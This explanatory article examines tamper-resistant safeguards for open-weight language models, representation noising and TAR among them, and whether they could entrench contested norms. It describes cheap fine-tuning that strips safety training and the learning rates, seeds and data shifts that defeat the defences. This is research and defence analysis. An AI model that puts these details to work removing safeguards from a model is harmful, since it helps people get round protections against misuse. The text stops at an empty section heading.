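# Tamper-resistant safeguards and the entrenchment of contested norms in open-weight models

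## Safety training, open weights and the lock-in argument

A tamper-resistant safeguard is a limit on an AI model's behaviour that the developer has trained to survive later changes to the model. Researchers design such safeguards mainly for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. They hope to stop people from using released models to cause serious harm, such as by making biological weapons. The same technique could in principle protect any rule a developer chose, including rules that many users reject. It is therefore relevant to an older worry that language models will lock in the norms of one company, culture or decade.

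### How a model acquires its norms

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers that capture what the model has learned (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Developers set these numbers in stages. During pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words), and at each step an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the model's prediction of the next token. Models pick up most of their core knowledge at this stage (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026).

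A model fresh from pretraining will continue almost any text. Safety training then teaches it which requests to refuse and how to behave. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. In another, the developer writes a list of desired norms, called a constitution, and trains the model to follow it. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) stresses how much control this gives developers over the values a model expresses, which need not match the average of its web text or even the personal views of the people who built it.

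Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Safety training works largely the same way, so further fine-tuning can usually undo it. Suppose a novelist downloads an open-weight model and asks it for a sexually explicit scene between two adult characters. The model declines because its safety training rewarded declining such requests. The novelist then fine-tunes it on romance fiction and asks again, and the model writes the scene.

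With a closed model, which a company runs on its own servers, the novelist could only complain to the company. The company can watch for misuse, put filters around the model and withdraw a bad version. These controls stop working once the weights are public, because users can switch off any filter outside the model and nobody can recall the copies. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, either as a refusal safeguard, which makes a model decline requests it could otherwise fulfil, or as a knowledge safeguard, which removes or withholds what the model knows about a subject.

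In this field, tampering means changing a released model's weights or internal activations (the intermediate values it computes while running). The term applies regardless of motive, so it covers both the novelist and a would-be poisoner. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives tampering by someone with a stated budget.

### Which norms people contest

A contested norm is a rule of model behaviour on which informed people, cultures or governments disagree. Rules on explicit fiction are an example, since adults and legal systems differ widely on the subject. Rules on political subjects, such as a disputed border or a government's record, are another, because one state may require an answer that another calls propaganda. The refusal to help with mass-casualty weapons is not contested, since hardly anyone outside the groups that want such weapons objects to it.

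Definitions can be contested too. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) gives the example of a model that defines a family as a man and a woman who marry and have children, which leaves out single parents, childless couples and same-sex couples. The norm lies in what the model presents as normal, even though it refuses nothing. The paper also discusses toxic speech, which has no single agreed definition. The word "queer" was widely considered a slur before the people it targeted reclaimed it, and automatic toxicity detectors wrongly flag the speech of historically marginalised groups more often than that of other groups.

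Wide agreement on a rule can also hide disagreement about which cases it covers. Most people would want a model to refuse to attack a hospital's computers, but the knowledge needed to attack a system overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to defend it. Researchers also have reasons to dissent. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) mentions a project that used models without safety filters because it aimed to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech.

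### The lock-in claim

In the argument about safeguards, lock-in is a state in which a norm persists because those who disagree with it cannot practically change it. The idea entered the discussion of language models through concerns about their training data. In 2021, Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* of "value lock", in which a model trained on a fixed body of text keeps repeating the outlook of that text after society has moved on. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* developed the point the same year, arguing that developers who do not keep updating a model risk enshrining temporary values and may make it harder for social movements to change language.

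Other work extended the worry from change over time to differences between cultures. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model, texts from outside the dominant norm of its training data and examined how the values embedded in them sometimes changed. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) examines how developers can avoid hard-coding today's dominant norms in ways that constrain later ethical change.

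Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *ProgressGym* that safety training does not remove the problem, because the people whose preferences guide the training share the moral blind spots of their time and the model learns them. Historically, moral progress such as the abolition of slavery has worked against lock-in. Even a model that kept up with current opinion would tend to reinforce lock-in, so the paper proposes training models to anticipate moral change and offers a testbed built on nine centuries of text.

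*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) presents a formal model of feedback between a language model and its users. The language model and N − 1 users all try to estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, every user gathers a little private evidence and combines it with the language model's estimate, which is based on the users' updated beliefs. Each user treats that estimate as independent evidence, although it partly reflects the user's own earlier opinion, so the same evidence is counted twice, and again in later rounds.

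Let λ₁ be the weight the model gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the model's, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own belief. Each trip round the loop multiplies the circulating confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is at most 1, the estimates approach the truth. If it exceeds 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while fresh evidence arrives at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh later evidence and the probability of reaching the truth is zero. With 100 users, the factor exceeds 1 when both weights are just above 0.1. But a large user base does not guarantee that the factor exceeds 1, because people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows.

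The evidence for such a loop outside the mathematics is thin. Qiu, He and colleagues simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority that had aggregated their own opinions, and the group drifted to an extreme on all four topics. The same small language model played every person, so the drift may partly reflect that model's tendencies. They also analysed 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT models. The diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time with GPT-4 and rose with GPT-3.5 Turbo. On their main measure, the slope of the trend fell at each of three version changes, but results on other measures only partly matched this. When they followed individual heavy users, two of six tests were statistically significant. They call the results early-stage evidence.

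The formal model also concerns a quantity with a true value, which a contested norm may not have. The loop runs through successive versions of a model, but a downloaded open-weight model is a fixed file that doesn't learn from its users unless somebody retrains it. The older worry of 2021 fits such a file better, since its norms stay as they were at release for as long as people run it unchanged.

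### The objection from cheap removal

Kapoor and colleagues count the ability to change a model's behaviour among the chief benefits of open weights. The developer of a closed model decides alone what behaviour is acceptable, and everyone who builds on the model inherits that decision. With open weights, the developer sets only the initial behaviour, since others can modify the model and specify something different. Kapoor and colleagues therefore expect more varied models and less of the cultural sameness that comes from many products relying on one system.

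The objection rests on research published in 2023. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) describes a study by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues in which 20 cents' worth of fine-tuning on a tiny dataset overrode many of the safety features of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Meta's open-weight Llama-2-Chat lost its safeguards at similar cost and effort. Fine-tuning on popular datasets with no harmful content could also weaken a model's safety, so users sometimes removed norms without intending to.

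Jain and colleagues offered an explanation that same year, which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues quote in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and a little further fine-tuning brings the hidden capability back. On this account, a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge in its weights, so a user can recover it with little retraining. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports roughly 7,000 models without safeguards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which suggests that removing safeguards has since become common.

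Being able to remove safeguards cheaply does not help everybody equally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users lack the skill or incentive to do so, and the largest open-weight models require hardware and expertise that few people have. Sharing partly makes up for this, because thousands of people can download a model that one person has retrained. A norm may still survive as a default that most people never question. Such a default has influence, possibly a great deal, but it is not locked in as long as the people who object to it can act.

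### The reply in premises

Tamper-resistant training threatens exactly this escape route. Its bearing on lock-in can be set out as an argument:

1. Some training method makes a model's safeguards survive retraining by the people who want to change them.
2. Developers apply that method to contested norms.
3. Those who disagree have no other practical way of changing the norms.
4. Therefore the norms are locked in.

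Each premise can fail separately, and different evidence bears on each. Premise 1 draws on work such as *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which introduced a method called TAR and reported that adversaries could not remove its safeguards even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues judge that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the premise is false if taken absolutely. It therefore needs to specify how much an adversary can spend. A safeguard that costs a few dollars to remove constrains almost nobody, while one that costs a million dollars constrains nearly everyone except states and large companies.

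Premise 2 is about what developers choose to do. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families, one from each of the organisations with the most downloads, and found no mention of tamper-resistant training. They point out that developers may have used it without documenting it, but they found no developer claiming to protect any norm this way, contested or otherwise.

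Premise 3 concerns more than a single model. A user who cannot change one model may be able to use a rival's, or an older release of the same one. Open release is irreversible, which troubles people who worry about misuse. It helps dissenters, however, because a developer that hardens its next model cannot recall the weights it has already released. The premise becomes more plausible if the alternatives fall far behind in capability, or if most capable models share the same norm.

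Even if the lock-in argument is wrong, habit and feedback between models and users could entrench a norm without tamper resistance.

### Needed, dangerous or ineffective

The case for durable safeguards starts from harm that has already occurred. People who make synthetic child sexual abuse material most commonly use modified open-weight image models, according to Casper and colleagues, and the makers of those models can neither see nor stop this use. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists this loss of visibility and the ease of removing safety features among its misuse risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes resistance to harmful fine-tuning a key research goal and describes the risks of open-weight models as an area of mutual interest because the models spread across borders.

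The amount of extra danger that open weights create is less certain. Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that research had not established the marginal risk, meaning the risk beyond what closed models and older tools such as web search already pose. In 2026, Casper and colleagues still called the comparison with closed models unclear. This uncertainty weakens the forecasts of catastrophe more than the concern about abuse imagery, because that harm is documented.

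Those who fear entrenchment can accept all of this and still object that, if open weights spread the power to define acceptable behaviour, a safeguard nobody could remove would return that power to the developer. The training procedure does not prevent this. It blocks whatever behaviour the examples in its harm dataset show, and a developer could include love scenes in that dataset as easily as material on nerve agents. This fear extends a literature about training data and feedback to a technique it did not address. It also remains a fear about future use, because there is little sign that developers use the technique at all.

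A more skeptical view is that current methods are too weak to prevent misuse or to entrench any norms. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls technical mitigations for open-weight models immature, and a forum post on biosecurity is titled *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*. Casper and colleagues want more research on durable safeguards, but they consider it unclear whether models can be made resistant enough to pose a meaningful barrier to tampering. They note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

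A safeguard too weak to stop a weapon-maker can still restrict a novelist who has fewer resources. A well-funded group with skilled engineers could remove a moderately durable safeguard that a small publisher or a minority-language community could not, in which case the safeguard would entrench the norm without preventing the misuse.

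## Representation noising

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to build a safeguard into a model's weights before release. The developer trains the model until its internal processing of harmful text resembles random noise, in the hope of leaving little for later fine-tuning to recover. Newer papers, such as *Gradient Immunity* (2026), still compare their defences with this one. The defence matters for contested norms because, in one experiment, it also blocked kinds of content left out of its training.

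### Harm as the defender designates it

In the formal setting, a defender, usually the developer, releases a safety-trained model. An attacker then fine-tunes it on prompts and answers until it can behave "in a way designated harmful by the defender". The defender also sets a threshold φ on a safety metric g, and the attack succeeds once the model's score on g exceeds φ.

This setting treats whatever content the developer designates as harmful in the same way, so a novelist who retrains a model on romance fiction counts as an attacker if the developer has designated explicit scenes as harmful. In an earlier paper, *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), Rosati and several of the same colleagues conceded that defining harm is contentious and may favour some groups at the expense of others. They also suggested extending the approach to health, legal, financial and military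 uses, which are risky without being explicitly harmful.

The earlier paper sets four conditions that a defended model should meet:

- Resistance: fine-tuning does not make the model harmful. In the strong version, no amount of training pushes it past φ. In the weak version, training gets there eventually, but only after more steps than the attacker can afford.
- Stability: the model does harmless tasks about as well as it did before the defence.
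- Generalization: the defence holds against examples the defender never had, whether they come from the same domain as the defence data or, which is harder, from a different one.
- Trainability: users can still fine-tune the model on harmless data about as quickly as they could an undefended one.

Representation noising aims at weak resistance. The earlier paper treats trainability, meaning that the defended model can still be fine-tuned for harmless purposes, as optional, since a model that nobody could retrain at all would also resist harmful retraining. It recommends trainability anyway, because people who only wanted harmless fine-tuning would otherwise press for ways to undo the defence. When the safeguard enforces a contested norm, trainability has a drawback, because a safeguard that leaves most users alone gives few of them a reason to work against it.

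### From representations to a loss

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-2-7B-chat. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. These activations are the model's internal representation of the text, and the model predicts the next token from them alone, so the input X affects the output Y only through the representation Z.

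Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the input X and the representation Z, it is I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z), where H(X) is the uncertainty about the input and H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains when the representation is known. Because the output Y depends on X only through Z, I(X;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Z). If the activations on a harmful text held no information about that text, the model could not produce a fitting continuation from them.

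Ordinary safety training leaves those activations largely intact and routes around them, which fits the "wrapper" account of Jain and colleagues. Rosati and colleagues therefore train the model, before release, to minimize a loss with three terms:

L = ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent

The stability term is the usual prediction error on harmless text, and keeping it low preserves the model's general ability. The ascent term is the same error on harmful answers, but with a minus sign, so training makes the model worse at predicting them. The noise term measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random draws from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The weights α and β scale the second and third terms.

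The noise term is needed because a model can satisfy the ascent term, making harmful answers unlikely, by changing mainly its last layers. The earlier layers then still represent harmful text in full, and fine-tuning only has to reconnect them to the output. Random noise is a useful target because activations that follow one fixed distribution for every harmful input carry no information about which input produced them.

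In the theory, the noise term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between two probability distributions. Computing it requires the probability distribution of the activations, and a defender has only a sample of harmful texts and the activations they produce. KL divergence is also not a true distance, since its value depends on which distribution comes first. In practice the researchers use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs only samples. Let z and z′ be activations on harmful texts, n and n′ random draws of noise, and k a similarity function that is near 1 for close points and near 0 for distant ones. Then:

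MMD² = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(n, n′)] − 2E[k(z, n)]

Here E is an average over samples. If the activations are distributed like the noise, an activation and a noise sample are as similar on average as two activations or two noise samples, and the terms cancel to zero. The formula's value also changes smoothly with the model's weights, so training can reduce it step by step.

The researchers apply the noise and ascent terms at every layer. Each harmful question appears twice in their data, once with a harmful answer and once with a safe one, typically a refusal. They exclude the question from both terms because a model has to understand a question to refuse it.

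They also offer a theoretical argument for the loss. They model fine-tuning as a path through the space of possible weights, estimate the probability that the path reaches a harmful model, and argue that minimizing I(X;Z) minimizes that probability. The derivation drops the random part of training and sets another term to zero, and they describe the result as approximate. The argument motivates the loss but does not guarantee that an attacker will need any particular number of fine-tuning steps.

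### Results on Llama-2-7B-chat

The main test used BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers. After fine-tuning a model on it, the researchers asked the model harmful questions it had not seen, and a classifier scored the answers from 0 to 1. The harmfulness figures are averages of these scores, so they are not attack success rates.

Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.05 as released. The researchers fine-tuned it at three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. After training on 10,000 harmful examples at the lowest rate, the undefended model scored 0.74 and the defended one 0.12. The defended model stayed between 0.08 and 0.13 across all six combinations of learning rate and dataset size. A model given extra safety training on 10,000 refusals scored 0.76 in the same test, so that training gave no protection.

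Both of the unusual terms in the loss were necessary. Without the noise term, the model scored 0.71 in the hardest test, compared with 0.12 with the full loss. Without the ascent term, it scored 0.77 even in the mildest test, where an undefended model scored 0.47.

These are best-case figures because the defence trained on the same examples that the attack later used, though this overlap probably explains little of the effect. When the defence and the attack used separate sets of 5,000 examples, the defended model scored 0.08 and the undefended one 0.35 at the lowest learning rate. The small scale of the attacks is a bigger limitation. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples took 26 minutes and cost 1.40 Canadian dollars by the researchers' estimate, so the 0.12 shows resistance only to attacks on about that budget.

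A very low score can also mean that the model has stopped writing sensible text. Partway through the attack, one defended Qwen model answered a question about stealing corn from the roadside with "corn corn is considered stolen by people who are eating corn". This counts as a success for the defence, even though the model is no longer useful to the user.

Scores on standard ability tests changed by at most two points out of 100. The defence had a clearer effect on a test of excessive caution, where full compliance with safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about the definition of a bomb, fell from 88% to 71%. Most of the difference became partial refusals. The defence therefore made the model more restrictive at release, before any tampering.

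To find out where in the model the defence takes effect, the researchers reapplied it with some layers frozen so it could not change them. They then fine-tuned each version on the 10,000 harmful examples at the lowest learning rate. Layer 0 is closest to the input.

| Layers frozen during the defence | Harmfulness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12 |
| 20 to 31 | 0.13 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.55 |
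| 0 to 10 | 0.73 |
| (no defence applied) | 0.74 |

With the first layers frozen, the defence had no effect. This supports the idea that a durable safeguard has to change the early layers, on which all later processing builds. Freezing only the last layer gave 0.67, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that freezing all of layers 20 to 31 did not weaken the defence. Rosati and colleagues note this discrepancy but do not explain it.

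It is less clear that the method removes information, as the theory requires. The researchers trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to tell harmful from harmless text using only the model's activations. On the version of the defence used for the main results, the probe's accuracy was 0.003 lower on average than on the original model, a difference that was not statistically significant. Its accuracy did drop significantly on a version with a different weighting. The researchers suggest that the main version may instead move the weights to a favourable position, presumably one from which harmful training makes poor progress. If so, the method is closer to a refusal safeguard that is hard to remove than to a knowledge safeguard.

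### Blocking what nobody listed

To test generalization, the researchers left five BeaverTails categories out of the defence training, then fine-tuned the defended model on 1,000 examples from those categories. At the lowest learning rate, the model scored 0.53 on sexually explicit content without the defence and 0.01 with it. In the other four categories (crime, privacy, toxic speech and violence), the undefended model scored between 0.40 and 0.52 and the defended one between 0.05 and 0.09.

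This helps a defender worried about weapons or fraud, since nobody can collect examples of every misuse in advance, but it is a problem for anyone worried about contested norms. Suppose a developer builds a harm dataset about violence and crime, and deliberately leaves out sex between adults because it sees no reason to restrict it. The finished model might still resist learning explicit material. Nobody at the company would have decided on that restriction, and a published description of the harm dataset would not mention it, so the novelist would find out by trying to train the model on explicit material.

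The experiment does not quite show that. The withheld examples were questions and answers from the same collection as the rest, and annotators had already marked them as unsafe. A novelist's training data would look very different. The 0.01 is also so low that the model may have been producing gibberish, though a writer of explicit fiction could not use a refusal either.

The protection did not extend to data from outside BeaverTails. HEX-PHI is a similar set of harmful questions, with different sources and formatting and a few extra categories such as malware. The defended model scored 0.74 after fine-tuning on 100 HEX-PHI examples but 0.06 after the same procedure with 100 BeaverTails examples, so the change of data caused the difference. The defence also failed to carry over to a task in which the model continues toxic passages. In the mildest version of that test, the defended model scored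 0.63 and the undefended one 0.40.

Together, these results suggest that the defence spreads more to text that resembles the harm dataset in source and format than to text that is harmful in a similar way. A developer would therefore struggle to predict from a list of categories which norms the safeguard covers. It might block material nobody objected to and miss material it was meant to block.

Running the defence on 230 other HEX-PHI examples was enough to close the gap, and harmfulness on the 100 attack examples fell to 0.01. A developer who wanted to extend the defence to a contested subject might need no more data than that.

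### What users could still teach the model

To test trainability, the researchers fine-tuned the defended and undefended models on five tasks that turn a description into structured data. In one, the model reads a description of a pub with five stars and prices from £30, and has to produce a record with fields for name, price range and rating. They chose such tasks because the model did them badly before training and much better afterwards. The defence made almost no difference to the scores, which measured word overlap with the correct record. Both models reached 0.83 on descriptions of video games and 0.74 on restaurants, and on each of the other three tasks their scores differed by at most 0.01.

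This shows that a business could still adapt the model to routine work, but not whether users could teach it different norms, because filling in a restaurant's price range involves none. A relevant test would fine-tune the defended model on material that its developer disapproves of and other people accept, such as explicit fiction or another country's account of a border dispute. In the formal setting, the defender decides what counts as harmful. If the defender includes this material, the model can count as trainable even if it blocks all fine-tuning toward dissenting norms.

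Ordinary fine-tuning could still weaken the safeguard. Rosati and colleagues trained the defended and undefended models on about 52,000 harmless general instructions, and GPT-4 rated their answers to harmful questions from 1 (harmless) to 5. The undefended model's score rose from 1.02 to 1.68, and the defended model's from 1.16 to 2.13. When they trained the models on a few examples of an absolutely obedient assistant, the undefended model rose to 4.2 and the defended one to 3.4. They count both tests as successes for the defence, which seems generous, since the defended model did worse than the undefended one in the first test and ended above the middle of the scale in the second. The results are mildly encouraging for people who object to a norm, because a safeguard that ordinary fine-tuning weakens is a poor way to make the norm permanent.

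### Limits the researchers report

Rosati and colleagues say their method should not yet be considered a comprehensive defence. Raising the learning rate above those in the main tests brought harmfulness back to 0.74, and longer training also overcame the defence in some cases. They also consider the failure on HEX-PHI a serious limitation, because real attackers are unlikely to use data that closely match the defender's.

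The results also depend too much on the random seed used in training, which ought to matter little. In the hardest test, the seed used for the main results gave a score of 0.11, while the defence failed with two other seeds, scoring 0.75 and 0.77. The researchers say that they picked the first seed at random and did not tune it, but the headline table still describes a favourable draw. Small changes to the defence's settings had similar effects. Doubling its learning rate gave 0.74, and a second pass through the defence data gave 0.78. The method could still be useful, because a developer could run it many times and release the version that tested best, but this would be laborious.

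Representation noising also needs paired data, which are expensive to collect. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, add that training layer by layer takes much more computing than lighter defences do. For a model of this size, it still took only under two hours on four graphics processors and cost roughly 2.80 Canadian dollars.

The method works only on a norm that the model already follows. When the researchers applied it to the plain Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, the harmfulness score fell to 0.08 at first. Fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples at the lowest learning rate then raised it to 0.63, not far below the undefended version's 0.71. Similarly, they left malicious code out of their experiments because the models they tried did not refuse to write it in the first place. A developer who wanted to entrench a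 contested norm would first have to instil it through ordinary safety training.

Later work has been more critical of representation noising than the 2024 paper that introduced it. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that the method and every other earlier defence they tested failed under standard fine-tuning once they varied the learning rate. Their paper, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, has the same lead author as the 2024 paper.

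## Adversarial meta-learning

Adversarial meta-learning, unlike representation noising, uses simulated attacks to build the defence. The developer repeatedly retrains a copy of the model as an attacker would, measures how the copy behaves, and adjusts the original so that the next simulated attack achieves less. Meta-learning is training that prepares a model for further training. Researchers normally use it to find weights from which a model can learn a new task in a few steps, but here they look for weights from which it learns a particular task slowly or not at all.

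### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, set out to make a released model no more useful for a harmful task than an untrained one, so that an adversary would gain nothing by starting from it. For an adversary with n training examples, they measure the model's advantage as:

E(θ) = max M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max M(f(θʳ, Dₙ))

Here θ is the released model's weights, θʳ a set of random weights, Dₙ the n examples of the harmful task, f a way of fine-tuning, and M the performance after fine-tuning. The formula takes the maximum because an adversary can try many fine-tuning settings and keep the best result. If E(θ) is zero or less, the release saved the adversary no data.

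Meta-learned adversarial censoring has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a copy of the model trains on the harmful task for K steps. In the outer loop, the developer measures the copy's error on the harmful task during these steps and changes the original weights to increase that error. The same update reduces the error on a task the model should still do well. The outer loop also strengthens the simulated attacker by tuning its learning rate and output layer.

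Maximizing the error alone leaves a loophole when a task has only two possible answers. A model that always gives the wrong answer has the largest possible error, but an adversary can get the right answers by reversing its outputs. Henderson and colleagues therefore apply the simple rescaling that best corrects the copy's outputs before they measure the error.

They tested the method on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies labelled with each person's occupation and gender. The aim was to block gender identification while keeping profession classification. They replaced the pronouns with "they" and "their" because otherwise even a model with random weights could identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, which left BERT-tiny with almost no advantage to remove.

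After 50,000 outer steps, the researchers fine-tuned the blocked model to identify gender. Their simulated adversary could try 50 combinations of settings and choose among them using the evaluation data, which a real adversary would not have. They repeated this search with six random seeds. At every dataset size, the blocked model learned to identify gender about as poorly as a model with random weights. An older method, which penalizes the harmful task without simulating any fine-tuning, gave no apparent protection. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to make the model resist adversaries who trained for up to 1,000 steps.

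The blocked model also classified professions better than ordinary BERT-tiny when both had few examples. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours their method, because the defence training had already included professions. They did not test whether the model could still learn other harmless tasks.

Henderson and colleagues' choice of which task to block is debatable. They point out that a government could use software that infers demographic traits to find and persecute minorities. But a researcher might need the same software to check whether biographies describe men and women differently. Henderson and colleagues accept that blocking a task involves a value judgement, and write that "it is up to the model creator to determine those values".

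### The attacker TAR is meant to stop

Rishub Tamirisa, Bhrugu Bharathi and colleagues adapted the approach to language models. They introduced their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2024 paper published at the ICLR conference in 2025.

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker who has the weights and can change them freely, but has only a limited computing budget, for example enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning. It excludes anyone willing to spend a significant fraction of the original pretraining cost, because that person could train a model without safeguards instead. The threat model covers only fine-tuning, not other ways of altering the weights or jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

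A safeguard counts as tamper-resistant if the model's safety score stays high after a broad range of strong attacks. This definition sets no threshold, so any claim of resistance depends on which attacks the researchers tried. Thousands of training steps can cost as little as tens of dollars, so a safeguard that held for only 500 steps would stop a novelist who gave up early but not one who kept training the model.

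### One round of training

The developer first installs an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering. To train refusals, the developer can use standard safety training. To block knowledge of a subject, Tamirisa and colleagues assign a fixed random vector to each token and train the model so that its activations on the harm dataset line up with those vectors. This scrambles the model's processing of the subject, but without further protection, the effect can be undone by fine-tuning.

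TAR then repeats the following round, 750 times in the knowledge experiments:

1. A copy of the model undergoes a simulated attack, consisting of 64 steps of fine-tuning. The developer draws the attack at random from a prepared set with different data and learning rates.
2. The developer computes a tamper-resistance loss on the attacked copy, using harmful text that the simulated attacker did not train on.
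3. On the original model, the developer computes a retain loss, which rises if the model gets worse at harmless text.
4. The developer combines the gradients of the two losses, updates the original model and discards the copy.

The objective is:

min over θ: λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

E is the average over simulated attacks, and the two λ values set the balance between durability and general ability. The retain loss combines the usual next-token prediction error with a penalty equal to the squared distance between the model's activations on harmless text and those it had before TAR training.

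Running a separate attack for every loss measurement would take too much compute, so the researchers take several measurements from each attack. A 64-step attack passes through many intermediate models, each of which is what a shorter attack would have produced. They compute the loss at points along the path, for example every fourth step, and add up the gradients. Even so, they needed eight high-end GPUs to train an 8-billion-parameter model.

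Such a safeguard can cover a lot of legitimate material, as the harm datasets show. For biosecurity, the simulated attackers trained on passages that a language model had labelled as cellular biology and on an existing biology dataset. For cybersecurity, they trained on about 18,000 write-ups from hacking competitions, which people enter legally to learn how to attack and defend systems. The aim was to withhold expert knowledge close to weapons work, but biology students and security trainees need much of it too.

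### The straight-through approximation

To update the original weights, the developer has to know how changing them would affect the model after the attack. An exact answer requires differentiating through all 64 steps of fine-tuning, which is impractical for a model with billions of parameters. TAR treats the attack as a displacement added to the starting weights:

attack(θ) = θ + d(θ)

The straight-through approximation treats d, the change the attack makes to the weights, as if it did not depend on the original weights θ. The developer computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

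Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, and the attacker's loss is ½(θ − 10)², so the attacker wants to reach 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance. One step moves θ from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 1.9, so raising the starting point by 1 raises the end point by 0.9. The straight-through approximation keeps the displacement fixed at 1, so it predicts that a step from 1 would end at 2, an increase of 1 instead of 0.9.

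The error grows with the length of the attack and the learning rate. After K steps at learning rate η, the true effect is (1 − η)^K, while the approximation always gives 1. With 64 steps at a rate of 0.001, the true effect is 0.94, close to the approximation. At a rate of 0.1, the true effect is about 0.001, because the attacker arrives almost exactly at 10 from either start. The approximation then greatly exaggerates how much the defender gains by moving the start. In a real model, it can also give the wrong update direction, since the parameters affect one another.

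A newer paper, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), gives a general bound for approximations of this kind. For small learning rates, and under assumptions about how smoothly the losses change, the relative error in the gradient is at most roughly:

η · [M₋ · T_test + M₊ · G · (T_test − T_train)]

T_test is the number of steps in the real attack, and T_train is the number in the simulated attack, which must not exceed T_test. M₋ and M₊ measure how quickly the slopes of the attacker's and defender's losses, respectively, can change, and G limits how steep the attacker's loss is relative to the defender's. In the one-parameter example, with a rate of 0.001 and 64 steps in both attacks, the bound is 0.064, but the actual error is 0.066 because the formula leaves out smaller terms.

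The second term shrinks as the simulated attack gets closer in length to the real one. This fits an experiment by Tamirisa and colleagues that varied the length of the simulated attack between 8 and 64 steps. Longer simulated attacks gave protection that lasted further into a 1,000-step test attack. A developer can therefore make the protection more durable by using more computing power, at least within that range.

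### Why entropy worked better than the attacker's loss

An attacker fine-tunes by reducing cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. One defence is to train the model so that this loss is as high as possible after the attack, and meta-learned adversarial censoring did so on BERT-tiny. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried it on a large language model, the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps and then fell quickly, because the model had learned only to delay the attack slightly. Maximizing cross-entropy can also make training unstable, because the loss has no upper limit.

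They had more success with entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely. Llama-3-8B, the Meta model trained with TAR, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its maximum entropy is log(128,256), or about 11.76. A model in that state has learned nothing useful from the attacker's data, and the attacker's loss is also about 11.76. As TAR training went on, entropy rose at every step of the simulated attacks instead of only the early ones.

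Entropy's ceiling cannot fully explain why it worked, because the cross-entropy loss in the comparison was also capped. A ceiling would stop the defender from scoring well by making a few early steps extremely bad. Tamirisa and colleagues present the difference between the two losses mainly as something they observed. They describe the goal as keeping the attacker's loss flat at a high level, rather than merely starting it higher.

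In one 1,000-step attack on the biosecurity safeguard, the model's entropy stayed near the maximum for about 200 steps, and the attacker's loss never fell below 7. The same attack on LLMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge, took fewer than 20 steps to reach the loss range in which the model recovers the blocked knowledge.

Maximizing entropy alone does not provide this protection. Without simulated attacks, biosecurity accuracy rose from 33.2% before tampering to 65.8% afterwards. Simulating attacks without maximizing entropy worked better, but still much less well than TAR. An adapted version of meta-learned adversarial censoring, with the attacker's loss capped at the maximum entropy, left accuracy at 50.6% after tampering and did more damage to general ability.

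### Results for knowledge safeguards

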